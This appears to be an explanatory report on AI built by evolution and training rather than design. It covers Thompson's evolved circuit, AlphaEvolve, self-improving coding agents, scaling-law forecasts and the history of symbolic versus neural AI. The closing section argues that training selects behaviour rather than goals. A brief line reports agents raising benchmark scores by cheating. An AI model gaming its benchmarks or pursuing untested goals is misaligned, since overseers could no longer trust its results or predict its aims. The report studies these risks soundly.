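Selection is random but favours programs with smaller errors, so it sometimes keeps a poor program or drops the best one. This preserves some variety in the population. In this run the best program goes into the next generation unchanged. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch of the third program with a new random one. The 2 becomes x ÷ x, which always equals 1, and the error happens to fall.

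Crossover swaps branches between two parents. The computer exchanges the branch x + 1 in the first program with the leftmost x in the second. One child is x, which is no use. The other is (x + 1) · x + 1, which multiplies out to exactly x² + x + 1.

The example is contrived, as the tutorial notes. A real run has thousands or millions of programs and takes many generations. Crossover typically accounts for about 90% of the operations, copying for 8% and mutation for 1%. In a large run, as in the example, a person specifies the ingredients and the test, and nobody writes the winning program. The example's winning program happens to be readable, and anyone who can multiply out brackets can prove that it is correct.

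Each test also provides more information in gradient descent than in evolution. The gradient gives a useful direction for adjusting every weight, while a fitness score measures only how well a whole program did. Evolution therefore needs a great deal of computation to set billions of weights, though it can search where no gradient exists.

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, and tested every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 array of cells, and it had no clock or outside components for measuring time, though the signals had periods around 100,000 times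 longer than a cell's response time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson started with 50 random strings and scored each by feeding the circuit ten half-second tones and comparing its average output voltage for the two frequencies. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

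Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit used. He fixed cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. All but 32 were unnecessary. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output. One of them didn't send its own result anywhere, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed its value. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

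A human engineer would avoid this kind of design. Engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other so that they can work out what the whole circuit will do. Selection had no such restriction, so it kept whatever scored well, including effects that a circuit diagram leaves out. Thompson couldn't explain how the circuit worked, even though he could read all 1,800 bits.

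Reliance on these effects made the circuit sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during the run, but began to make errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded it into another corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. This would improve reliability by making the test more demanding, without anyone having to understand the circuit.

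The test took some skill to write. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the final version so that circuits that merely copied the input would score zero. Without that correction, small measurement effects gave these circuits a positive score, and the population got stuck on them.

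### AlphaEvolve

Random mutations usually break a working program. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead propose changes that a programmer might try. *Evolution through Large Models* used language models as mutation operators, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), and Google DeepMind has since developed the idea on a much larger scale.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves programs up to hundreds of lines long. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The system picks an earlier program from its database, puts it in a prompt with some other good ones and their scores, and has a language model write an edit. It then runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many suggestions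 quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to do this with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they didn't work on larger matrices when blocks of numbers were treated as single entries. The new method does, so the saving compounds with each level of blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels, which reduces the number of multiplications to $(48/49)^5 \approx 0.90$ of what Strassen's method needs, a saving of about 10%.

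Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Other people can check these constructions themselves, so they don't have to trust the language model.

Inside Google, AlphaEvolve produced a formula for choosing which machine in a data centre should run a job:

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

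Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job needs half of each, the machine scores −3. If it needs 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the machine scores −5.25. The formula therefore avoids filling a machine unevenly, which would leave spare memory that no job could use. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. They preferred it to a trained neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict what it would do.

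Nobody derived this formula from a theory of scheduling, but a reader can work out roughly why it helps in a few minutes. Thompson's circuit was hard to explain this way because its score depended on physical details that no diagram showed. An evolved program depends only on its code, so how easy it is to understand depends mainly on how long and tangled the code is, and this small formula is close to the best case.

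AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Its developers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Results got worse when the system always started from the same program instead of building on earlier successes, and when it used only a small language model. This suggests that selecting successful programs and proposing good changes both matter.

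Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. All these systems need a test that a computer can run, and writing a good one can be the hardest part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, specialists spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Thompson had the same difficulty with his tones thirty years earlier.

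### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve improves a program that the user supplies, but a more ambitious idea is a program that improves itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. It is a clear example of principled development, but nobody has built a practical one because such proofs are infeasible for realistic programs. Even a plausible change, such as giving a coding program another tool, may improve or worsen its performance depending on the language model it uses.

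*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

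After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On all of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as viewing a file by line numbers, replacing an exact piece of text, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

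The winning agent's score may overstate the gain, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't noticeably easier. Still, most of the gain remained on the full benchmark, and some of it carried over to conditions not used for selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model.

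They also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so a bad change held back everything after it. The full system beat both. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, which may explain why keeping lower-scoring agents helped.

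This system improved only the ordinary code around its language model, where people could inspect every edit. The model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues proposed letting agents retrain the model itself, but left that for later because of the computation required. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks without retraining.

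*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by letting an agent also edit the procedure it uses to propose and make improvements, and by allowing tasks that don't involve coding. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an intermediate system from 2025, rates an agent by what its whole line of descendants achieves instead of by its own score. It solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, according to a survey of such systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the 50.0% above, because the tasks differ.

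These systems still can't prove that a change is beneficial. They judge changes by benchmark scores, which are good evidence only if the benchmark measures what people want. Agents have sometimes raised their scores by cheating.

### Predicting what training will produce

Users of these evolutionary systems can at least read the programs they get. The language models that write the code come from gradient descent, and their developers would like to know before training what a model will be able to do. They can predict one thing quite well, which is the average error on text. It follows a scaling law, a simple curve relating error to the amount of computing used in training:

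$$L(C)=E+aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computing, and $E$ is the error that no amount of training would remove. Researchers estimate all three constants from smaller models. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing reduces the removable part of the error by about 11%.

But people use language models for particular abilities, which are harder to predict than average error. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that appear as models grow. This is a different use of "emergent" from the emergent methods in this report. On some tasks, such as reasoning in several steps, small models did no better than chance, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain size. Many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast what a larger model would do.

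In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and scores only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As models grow, $p$ might rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The score would then go from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability. A measure that gives credit for each digit would show steady progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as a jump in accuracy and exact-match scores while the underlying probabilities follow a smooth curve.

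This is a strong argument against treating the jumps as mysterious changes inside the model. It has less force against the practical worry, because a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so usefulness jumps even though $p$ rose smoothly. The argument helps with forecasting only if someone measures $p$ in the smaller models and knows how it relates to success on the whole task.

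Since those two papers, researchers have mostly worked on the forecasting problem directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several approaches. One group argued in 2024 that an ability depends more closely on a model's average error than on its number of weights, and often appears once the error falls below some threshold. Another group trained small models further on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the shift to estimate the scale at which it would appear without the extra training. In 2025, a third group used a model's error on one collection of text to predict the error on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computing.

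*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy often followed simple curves when researchers controlled how the models were trained. The curves often failed across models that different developers had trained in different ways, partly because of noisy scores and sudden jumps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that reliably predicting performance on particular tasks "remains a challenge".

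These forecasts also require a task that someone has already thought of and can score, so they give little warning of an ability that nobody has looked for. Training after the main run, which teaches a model to follow instructions or use tools, can also change its performance a great deal while adding little to the computing total. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so two models that used similar amounts of computing may perform very differently. A developer can therefore know a model's size, data and computing budget exactly, predict its average error closely, and still have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

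## Why researchers choose methods that work before they are understood

Most AI researchers now train a system and then test it to find out what it can do. Many resisted this approach until it outperformed their own. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer vision researcher's memory of a conference in October 2012, where competitors in the ImageNet contest presented their results. Their programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. In the researcher's account, the three best conventional entries had error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%, and then Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky reported 17%. The published figures differ slightly, at 26.2% for the runner-up and 15.3% for Krizhevsky's neural network.

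The specialists in the room had spent about ten years refining hand-designed methods and expected a competitor to be able to explain why each part of a program was there. One asked whether the network would still recognise an object if the image moved. Krizhevsky knew little about computer vision and didn't understand the question, so Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks in the 1980s, answered it for him. People have probably embellished the story since. But the specialists had little basis for disputing the result, because the network had won by ten points on a test that everyone had accepted.

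### Scores and labels

A benchmark such as ImageNet lets people compare methods without agreeing on a theory. Krizhevsky could win without knowing the field's debates, and a funder who understood none of the methods could see which had the lowest error. Someone with a promising theory of vision has no comparable way to show progress until the theory produces a working program. ImageNet's score also didn't measure how well anyone could explain a program, so a competitor who gave up half a point of accuracy to keep a program understandable did worse.

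The contest also relied on a less laborious way of getting knowledge into a machine. To teach a program about cats by hand, someone has to write rules that distinguish a cat in a photograph from a small dog, which people are very bad at. Labelling a photograph "cat" takes a few seconds. If each label takes ten seconds and five people check every image, labelling 1.2 million images takes about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine years of one person's work. Lenat's staff needed about 100 person-years for the first million axioms in Cyc. This comparison overstates the advantage of labelling, because a good axiom covers many cases and a label covers one photograph. But labelling needs no experts, and training a language model on plain text needs no labellers, because the next word of the text serves as the label.

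### The bitter lesson

Data and benchmarks were useful partly because computers kept getting faster. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, which is nearly true during one project but badly wrong over a career. If the power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold in three years but about a thousandfold in twenty. Suppose a team can immediately gain ten points on a benchmark by building expert knowledge into its program, or it can use a general method that starts ten points lower and gains three points with each doubling. The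 general method takes almost seven years to catch up, so a researcher with a three-year grant does better by using expert knowledge. This is why, Sutton observed, building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". Later it stops helping, and it may get in the way because it makes a program harder to scale up.

Sutton gave four cases in which general methods beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess complained that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision,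 neural networks displaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover them.

Sutton chose these cases himself, and more computation helped in all four. It helped much less in general theorem proving, where the number of possible proofs grows too quickly for faster computers to search. The lesson therefore applies to methods that keep improving with more computation, which researchers often can't identify in advance. The successful systems also still use human knowledge. Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, credit the 1997 chess program with a clever way of evaluating positions, though they agree that most of its strength came from search. Vision networks that use convolution have a built-in assumption that a pattern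 is worth detecting wherever it appears in a picture.

Later evidence gives Sutton's argument some support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to his principles. Because the analysis only shows what researchers chose to work on, it can't show how the abandoned methods would have done with the same effort. The article also cites a more direct comparison in reinforcement learning, where general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for that field.

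Sutton's argument doesn't require a method to be opaque. People wrote the chess program's search procedure and could follow every step of it. But learning, the other method he says scales, produces weights that nobody can read. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes that the fastest way to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. A reader of that post objected that understanding often comes from working machines. The Wright brothers began with the published aerodynamic data, found much of it to be wrong, and collected their own. They solved the problem of steering once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

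The point about the history of flight is fair, but the Wright brothers were measuring the forces that kept a wing up. A developer who trains a larger model and records its score learns that it works better, which is a much smaller step towards knowing why.

### Machines that suited some ideas better than others

Faster computers help a method only if it runs well on them. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks, which most researchers didn't accept as promising until about three decades after the main components existed. She dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963 and its combination with convolutional networks to 1989.

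Ordinary processors of the period were poorly suited to the arithmetic that networks need. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result. But an ordinary processor carried out instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory along a single channel, so it spent much of its time waiting. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and films, can do many simple multiplications at once. Researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could classify cats. According to Hooker, another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

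Software also affected which methods researchers chose. Until the mid-1990s, AI departments expected their students to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical expressions. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people who wanted to build one used lower-level languages such as C++. Good shared tools for neural networks became available only in the 2000s.

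The hardware lottery explains why neural networks succeeded late better than it explains why logic stalled. Several specialised machines of the 1980s suited logic programming, including the Connection Machine of 1985 and the computers of Japan's fifth-generation project. Symbolic AI had suitable languages, machines designed for it and a generation of trained students, but it still ran into the frame problem and the labour of entering knowledge by hand. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her essay comes closest to a test with capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better handle rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. This shows that the hardware put them at a disadvantage, but they might have failed anyway.

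Once a method is ahead, the hardware tends to keep it there. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and warns that chips built for them may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for machines that aren't yet widely available, which helps create a market for them. That strategy is easier for a large company than for a university group.

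### The perceptron controversy

The usual story of how networks lost to logic in the first place is about a proof. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machine could and couldn't do. The best-known example is the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single threshold unit multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To get all four cases right, it needs

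$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

These conditions are, in order, for no active inputs, the first input alone, the second alone, and both together. The two middle conditions imply that $w_1+w_2$ is greater than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$ because $\theta$ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

One extra unit removes the problem. If it detects when both inputs are on and subtracts 2 from the total, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time. The proof therefore doesn't apply to networks with more layers. Researchers lacked a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the work to them would be unproductive, but they presented this as a judgement, not a proven result.

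In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) asked how a limited theorem became a reason to abandon the whole approach. He examined the technical arguments, along with interviews and letters from participants, and found that researchers at the time read the results in quite different ways, which sociologists call interpretative flexibility. The official reading, that further progress with networks was impossible, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. It helped to justify the authority and the funding system that the symbolic school was establishing. Olazaran adds that when networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history of the debate, although the theorems hadn't changed.

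*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993), an earlier and longer account, follows three groups separately through the end of the controversy. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned its trainable units into adaptive filters, which became useful in telecommunications. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic methods and built Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with logic. Rosenblatt continued working on networks with a shrinking budget until his death in 1971. These different paths make it hard to believe that one book decided the controversy, though Yudkowsky was still repeating in 2008 that the book had stopped the research for ten years.

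Olazaran's evidence shows that the mathematics didn't force anyone to give up on neural networks, though not that networks would have succeeded in the 1970s with better funding. More money might have brought practical backpropagation forward by several years, but researchers would still have lacked the graphics chips and labelled photographs that Krizhevsky had in 2012.

### What researchers cited, and who paid them

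Cardon and colleagues traced the same rivalry through citations. They searched the Web of Science database and found 65,522 publications on symbolic topics, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", and 106,278 on connectionist topics, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They then compared how often other publications cited each collection between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the growth of the database. Connectionist work led in the early years, symbolic work overtook it in the early 1960s, and connectionist work clearly led again from the mid-1990s.

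They also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking those who were often cited together. A clustering program divided the map into two groups, with Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell in one and Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun in the other. Even prominent critics of symbolic AI, such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, were in the symbolic group, presumably because people cited them in the same arguments as the researchers they criticized.

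The turning point in the citation counts came well before the ImageNet result, which doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers changed sides when they saw a benchmark. The search terms may partly explain this, because any engineer or chemist who used a small neural network to fit measurements would count as connectionist, whatever they thought about building minds. The figures measure how much people used and discussed each family of methods, and only indirectly how many believed in it as a route to general intelligence.

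Cardon and colleagues make the stronger claim that the shift came from a long controversy in which researchers redefined their machines and goals, not from one scientific model being more valid than another. They are partly right, because someone had to decide that predicting labels was the task that mattered, and researchers who cared about explanation had reason to object. But once researchers had agreed on the test, alliances between them did not contribute to the network's lead.

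Companies then had a reason to invest, and their money affected what others studied. In a 2020 study, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analyzed AI papers from a large preprint server. They identified topics from the papers' wording and measured how evenly the research was spread across them. The variety of topics had stopped growing in the preceding years. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range than academic ones, concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and had more influence. Such a study can't show whether the narrowing was premature. If deep learning is the best route, researchers ought to concentrate on it. But a young researcher who prefers another route will find fewer colleagues, fewer jobs and less equipment, even if the idea is good.

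### Were the network researchers in a hurry?

For most of the field's history, an impatient researcher would have done better with logic than with emergent methods, although people who favour careful theory sometimes suspect that emergent methods attract the impatient. Symbolic programs were proving theorems and solving algebra problems by the early 1960s. In 1963 the American defence research agency, ARPA, gave MIT over $2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's AI group. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

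Disappointed by the results, the American government cut its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government cut most of its AI funding after another in 1973. Expert systems attracted funding again in the 1980s. One called XCON, which chose the components for customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan began its fifth-generation project in 1982, and other governments responded with their own programmes. By the end of the decade the market for specialised LISP computers had collapsed, and many firms had found expert systems too expensive to maintain. The company that made the Connection Machine later went bankrupt when its defence funding ran out.

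Network researchers could be hasty too. In 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the perceptron, told reporters that it expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. But those who stayed with networks after the 1960s waited decades for their reward. As the story of the 2012 conference goes, someone asked LeCun whether the winning models differed fundamentally from the ones he invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were "exactly the same".

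Sutton's argument also supports this, since he says that researchers who want quick results build expert knowledge into their systems. Impatient researchers seem to choose whichever method is producing results fastest, which was symbolic AI in the 1960s and 1980s and has been neural networks since 2012. This is enough to explain why haste and opaque methods occur together today, especially with laboratories competing to release the next model, and it gives no reason to think that opaque methods cause haste.

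### Waiting for intelligence to emerge

Some researchers also built systems before understanding them because they believed intelligence would appear by itself once a system had enough of the right parts. Connell and Livingston called this attitude "Just add more X!" and listed it as emergence in their classification of routes to AI. They included learning and evolution in this category, along with plans to write logical axioms for every area of human thought and to enter about a million everyday facts. Lenat's hope that Cyc would begin to teach itself once it had enough knowledge fits this description as well as any hope about neural networks does. Connell and Livingston put neural networks under emulation, the copying of something already known to be intelligent.

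Connell and Livingston acknowledged that the idea had worked for chess, but they wanted to know whether anyone could predict how much more of the ingredient a task would need, or whether performance would level off too low. Researchers can now use scaling laws to answer part of that question for a language model's average error, but not for most particular abilities.

In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky objected to people saying "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained intelligence. Everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller parts, so the statement rules out almost nothing, and someone who accepts it can't predict anything new about minds. He suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence conveyed any less. He had no objection to saying that something emerges from a specific mechanism, as chemistry emerges from the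 interactions of atoms.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergent" by defining it. A system's property is emergent if it comes from the interaction of the parts and no part has it even to a tiny degree. Calling consciousness emergent in the brain then implies that single neurons aren't conscious at all, which could turn out to be false. The post compares this with calling a sorting algorithm recursive, meaning that it solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. That description isn't enough to write the program, but it narrows down which algorithms it could be.

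A commenter answered that the definition is far too broad, since it would make weighing more than a kilogram an emergent property of the brain, because no neuron weighs that much. Another quoted Yudkowsky's remark from 2009 that everyone who defends the word gives it a different meaning. The defence establishes that "emergent" can carry some information, but very little that is useful to a builder. A programmer who learns that an algorithm is recursive can look for the smaller versions of the problem, but learning that intelligence isn't located in any single neuron doesn't show them how to connect the neurons.

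### Likeness to the brain, and the appeal of mystery

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about the reasons people gave for choosing neural networks. One was that networks resemble the brain. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he compared this to building a flying machine when all one knows about flight is that birds do it. A builder who lacks the concept of lift can't tell which features of a bird matter, and may spend years on feathers. In *Failure By Affective Analogy* he described a looser argument, in which people recommend networks as distributed, flexible and creative, and contrast them with logic, which they call centralised and rigid. He compared them to an alchemist who adds lemon glazing to a recipe for gold because both are yellow. Such words make a method sound attractive but don't explain how it will produce intelligence.

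Researchers also chose neural networks because logic-based programs had failed. In a post on logical and connectionist AI, Yudkowsky pointed out that this failure favours networks only if there are no other possible methods. A thousand failed logic programs show very little about which of the many remaining methods will succeed. He added that networks had also gone thirty years without producing general intelligence, and that this alone didn't justify any conclusion either.

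Some enthusiasts found a method more appealing because nobody understood it. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a man who finds neural networks wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that this ignorance is a fact about the observer, so it can't be what makes the networks work.

That is correct, but he overlooks a related advantage. A builder who insists on understanding every part can use only mechanisms that people can understand. Thompson's search had more designs to choose from because he was willing to accept one he couldn't explain, even though his ignorance itself contributed nothing to the evolved circuit.

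Readers of the post raised a different objection. One wrote that there is no guarantee every problem will yield to insight. Another thought that some systems are a mass of details that a builder has to master one by one, which is close to what Sutton later concluded about minds. The same reader thought the record of great insights in AI gave little reason to count on more. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact theory of intelligence exists is a separate question from whether people will find it in a reasonable time. He also praised the statistical learning research of the day because its practitioners could often say what kind of regularity in the data their algorithms relied on.

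### What deep learning refuted

Language models now do a great deal that nobody knew how to program in 2008, and readers have since gone back to these posts to argue about whether Yudkowsky had predicted that networks would fail. The critics have some strong lines to quote. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* lists five ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- running the best available neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as a brain
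- waiting for the Internet to become complex enough to think
- entering a huge number of common-sense facts
- copying a brain from detailed scans
- evolving intelligence with enormous computing power

Yudkowsky wrote that the last two would eventually work, but he didn't say this of the others. *Failure By Affective Analogy* says more bluntly, "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't."

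His defenders point out that, directly after the list, he wrote that the belief in building AI without understanding it is "not necessarily false". They read the posts as an attack on bad reasons for confidence. A person can think that networks will work and also that most people who think so have poor reasons. His defenders add that networks were unimpressive in 2008, when reading handwritten digits might count as a good result, and that almost everyone misjudged how soon they would improve.

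His rule about knowing in advance has done badly as a general prediction, though his defenders are right that he never said outright that neural networks would fail. He added caveats, explaining that a designer need not foresee the program's exact internal state, but he still asked for a good idea of how, specifically, it would succeed. GPT-3's developers could predict its average error but had no step-by-step account of how it would come to translate or write code, and it did both. The analogy with flight has the same weakness, because the Montgolfier brothers' balloon flew even though they believed that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted it.

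Yudkowsky's other objections still hold. Saying that an ability "will emerge" still doesn't explain how a language model adds two numbers. Resemblance to the brain also turned out to be a poor guide to which methods would work. Convolution borrowed from studies of animal vision, but transformers owe little to neuroscience, and researchers who tried to copy the brain more closely haven't done better. The networks of 2008 resembled the brain about as much as those of 2020, so the difference in what they could do must have another explanation, such as more data, more computing power and better training methods. By 2023 Yudkowsky was saying that developers adjust huge arrays of numbers until the system works for reasons nobody can explain, and he regarded this as a danger.

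### Whether scaling will be enough for AGI

Researchers who accept the success of deep learning still disagree about how far it will go. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

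The survey is useful evidence about opinion, but the respondents chose to take part, and academics have less experience than company researchers of training the largest models. The respondents also answered before a further eighteen months of advances. Language models in 2026 are much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks than the ones they had in mind, and a sceptic who expected scores to level off in 2025 was wrong.

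It's harder to say whether the majority was wrong about AGI, because "scaling up current approaches" can mean two things. If it means training a larger network on more text, recent progress is a poor test of their view, since developers have also added training on problems with checkable answers, more computation for each question, and tools such as program interpreters. If the phrase includes all of these, the 76% seem to have underestimated how much improvement remained, though they may still be right to doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. The scaling laws don't show whether it will, because nobody knows what level of error, if any, would amount to general intelligence.

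## The argument that building without understanding is dangerous

Developers who can't forecast a model's abilities can still measure many of them after training. It is harder to measure what a system will try to achieve once the tests are over. The best-known argument that emergent methods are dangerous starts from this difficulty, and it has four premises:

1. Training and evolution select systems for their behaviour under test, not for the goals behind that behaviour.
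2. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour under test.
3. The builders therefore can't say what the system will pursue in new conditions.
4. In a very capable system, the harm from a wrong goal may be irreversible.

If all four are true, people who build a very capable system this way take a serious risk even if it passes every test. A goal here is an outcome that a system steers towards, changing its actions when circumstances change. The system doesn't need to have feelings about the outcome or dislike anyone. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that indifference is the more likely danger. People need energy and other scarce resources to live, and a powerful AI might use those resources for something else.

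### What a chess tournament would preserve

Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early version of the first premise, applied to evolution, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. By "Friendly AI" he meant AGI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. He imagined someone who copies a simple AI many times, mutates the copies at random and keeps the ones that play chess best. A mutation that destroyed a feature unused in chess wouldn't hurt a copy's play and might save time, so the process would gradually remove such features. If the original AI wanted to win for the sake of some larger purpose, that purpose would disappear too, leaving only a drive to win. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power this process might produce a superintelligence, but probably not a Friendly one. He admitted that he didn't know what it would be like.

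He also thought people were wrong to assume that evolution always produces a wish to survive and reproduce. The chess AI would learn to protect its pawns because they are often under threat, but not its own memory, which never is. Nine years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that evolutionary pressure would select AIs for values that maximise reproduction. The two claims are compatible if the second is about AIs that compete freely for resources instead of playing in a tournament. Even so, predictions about what an evolved system will want seem to depend heavily on how it was selected, which gives the third premise some support.

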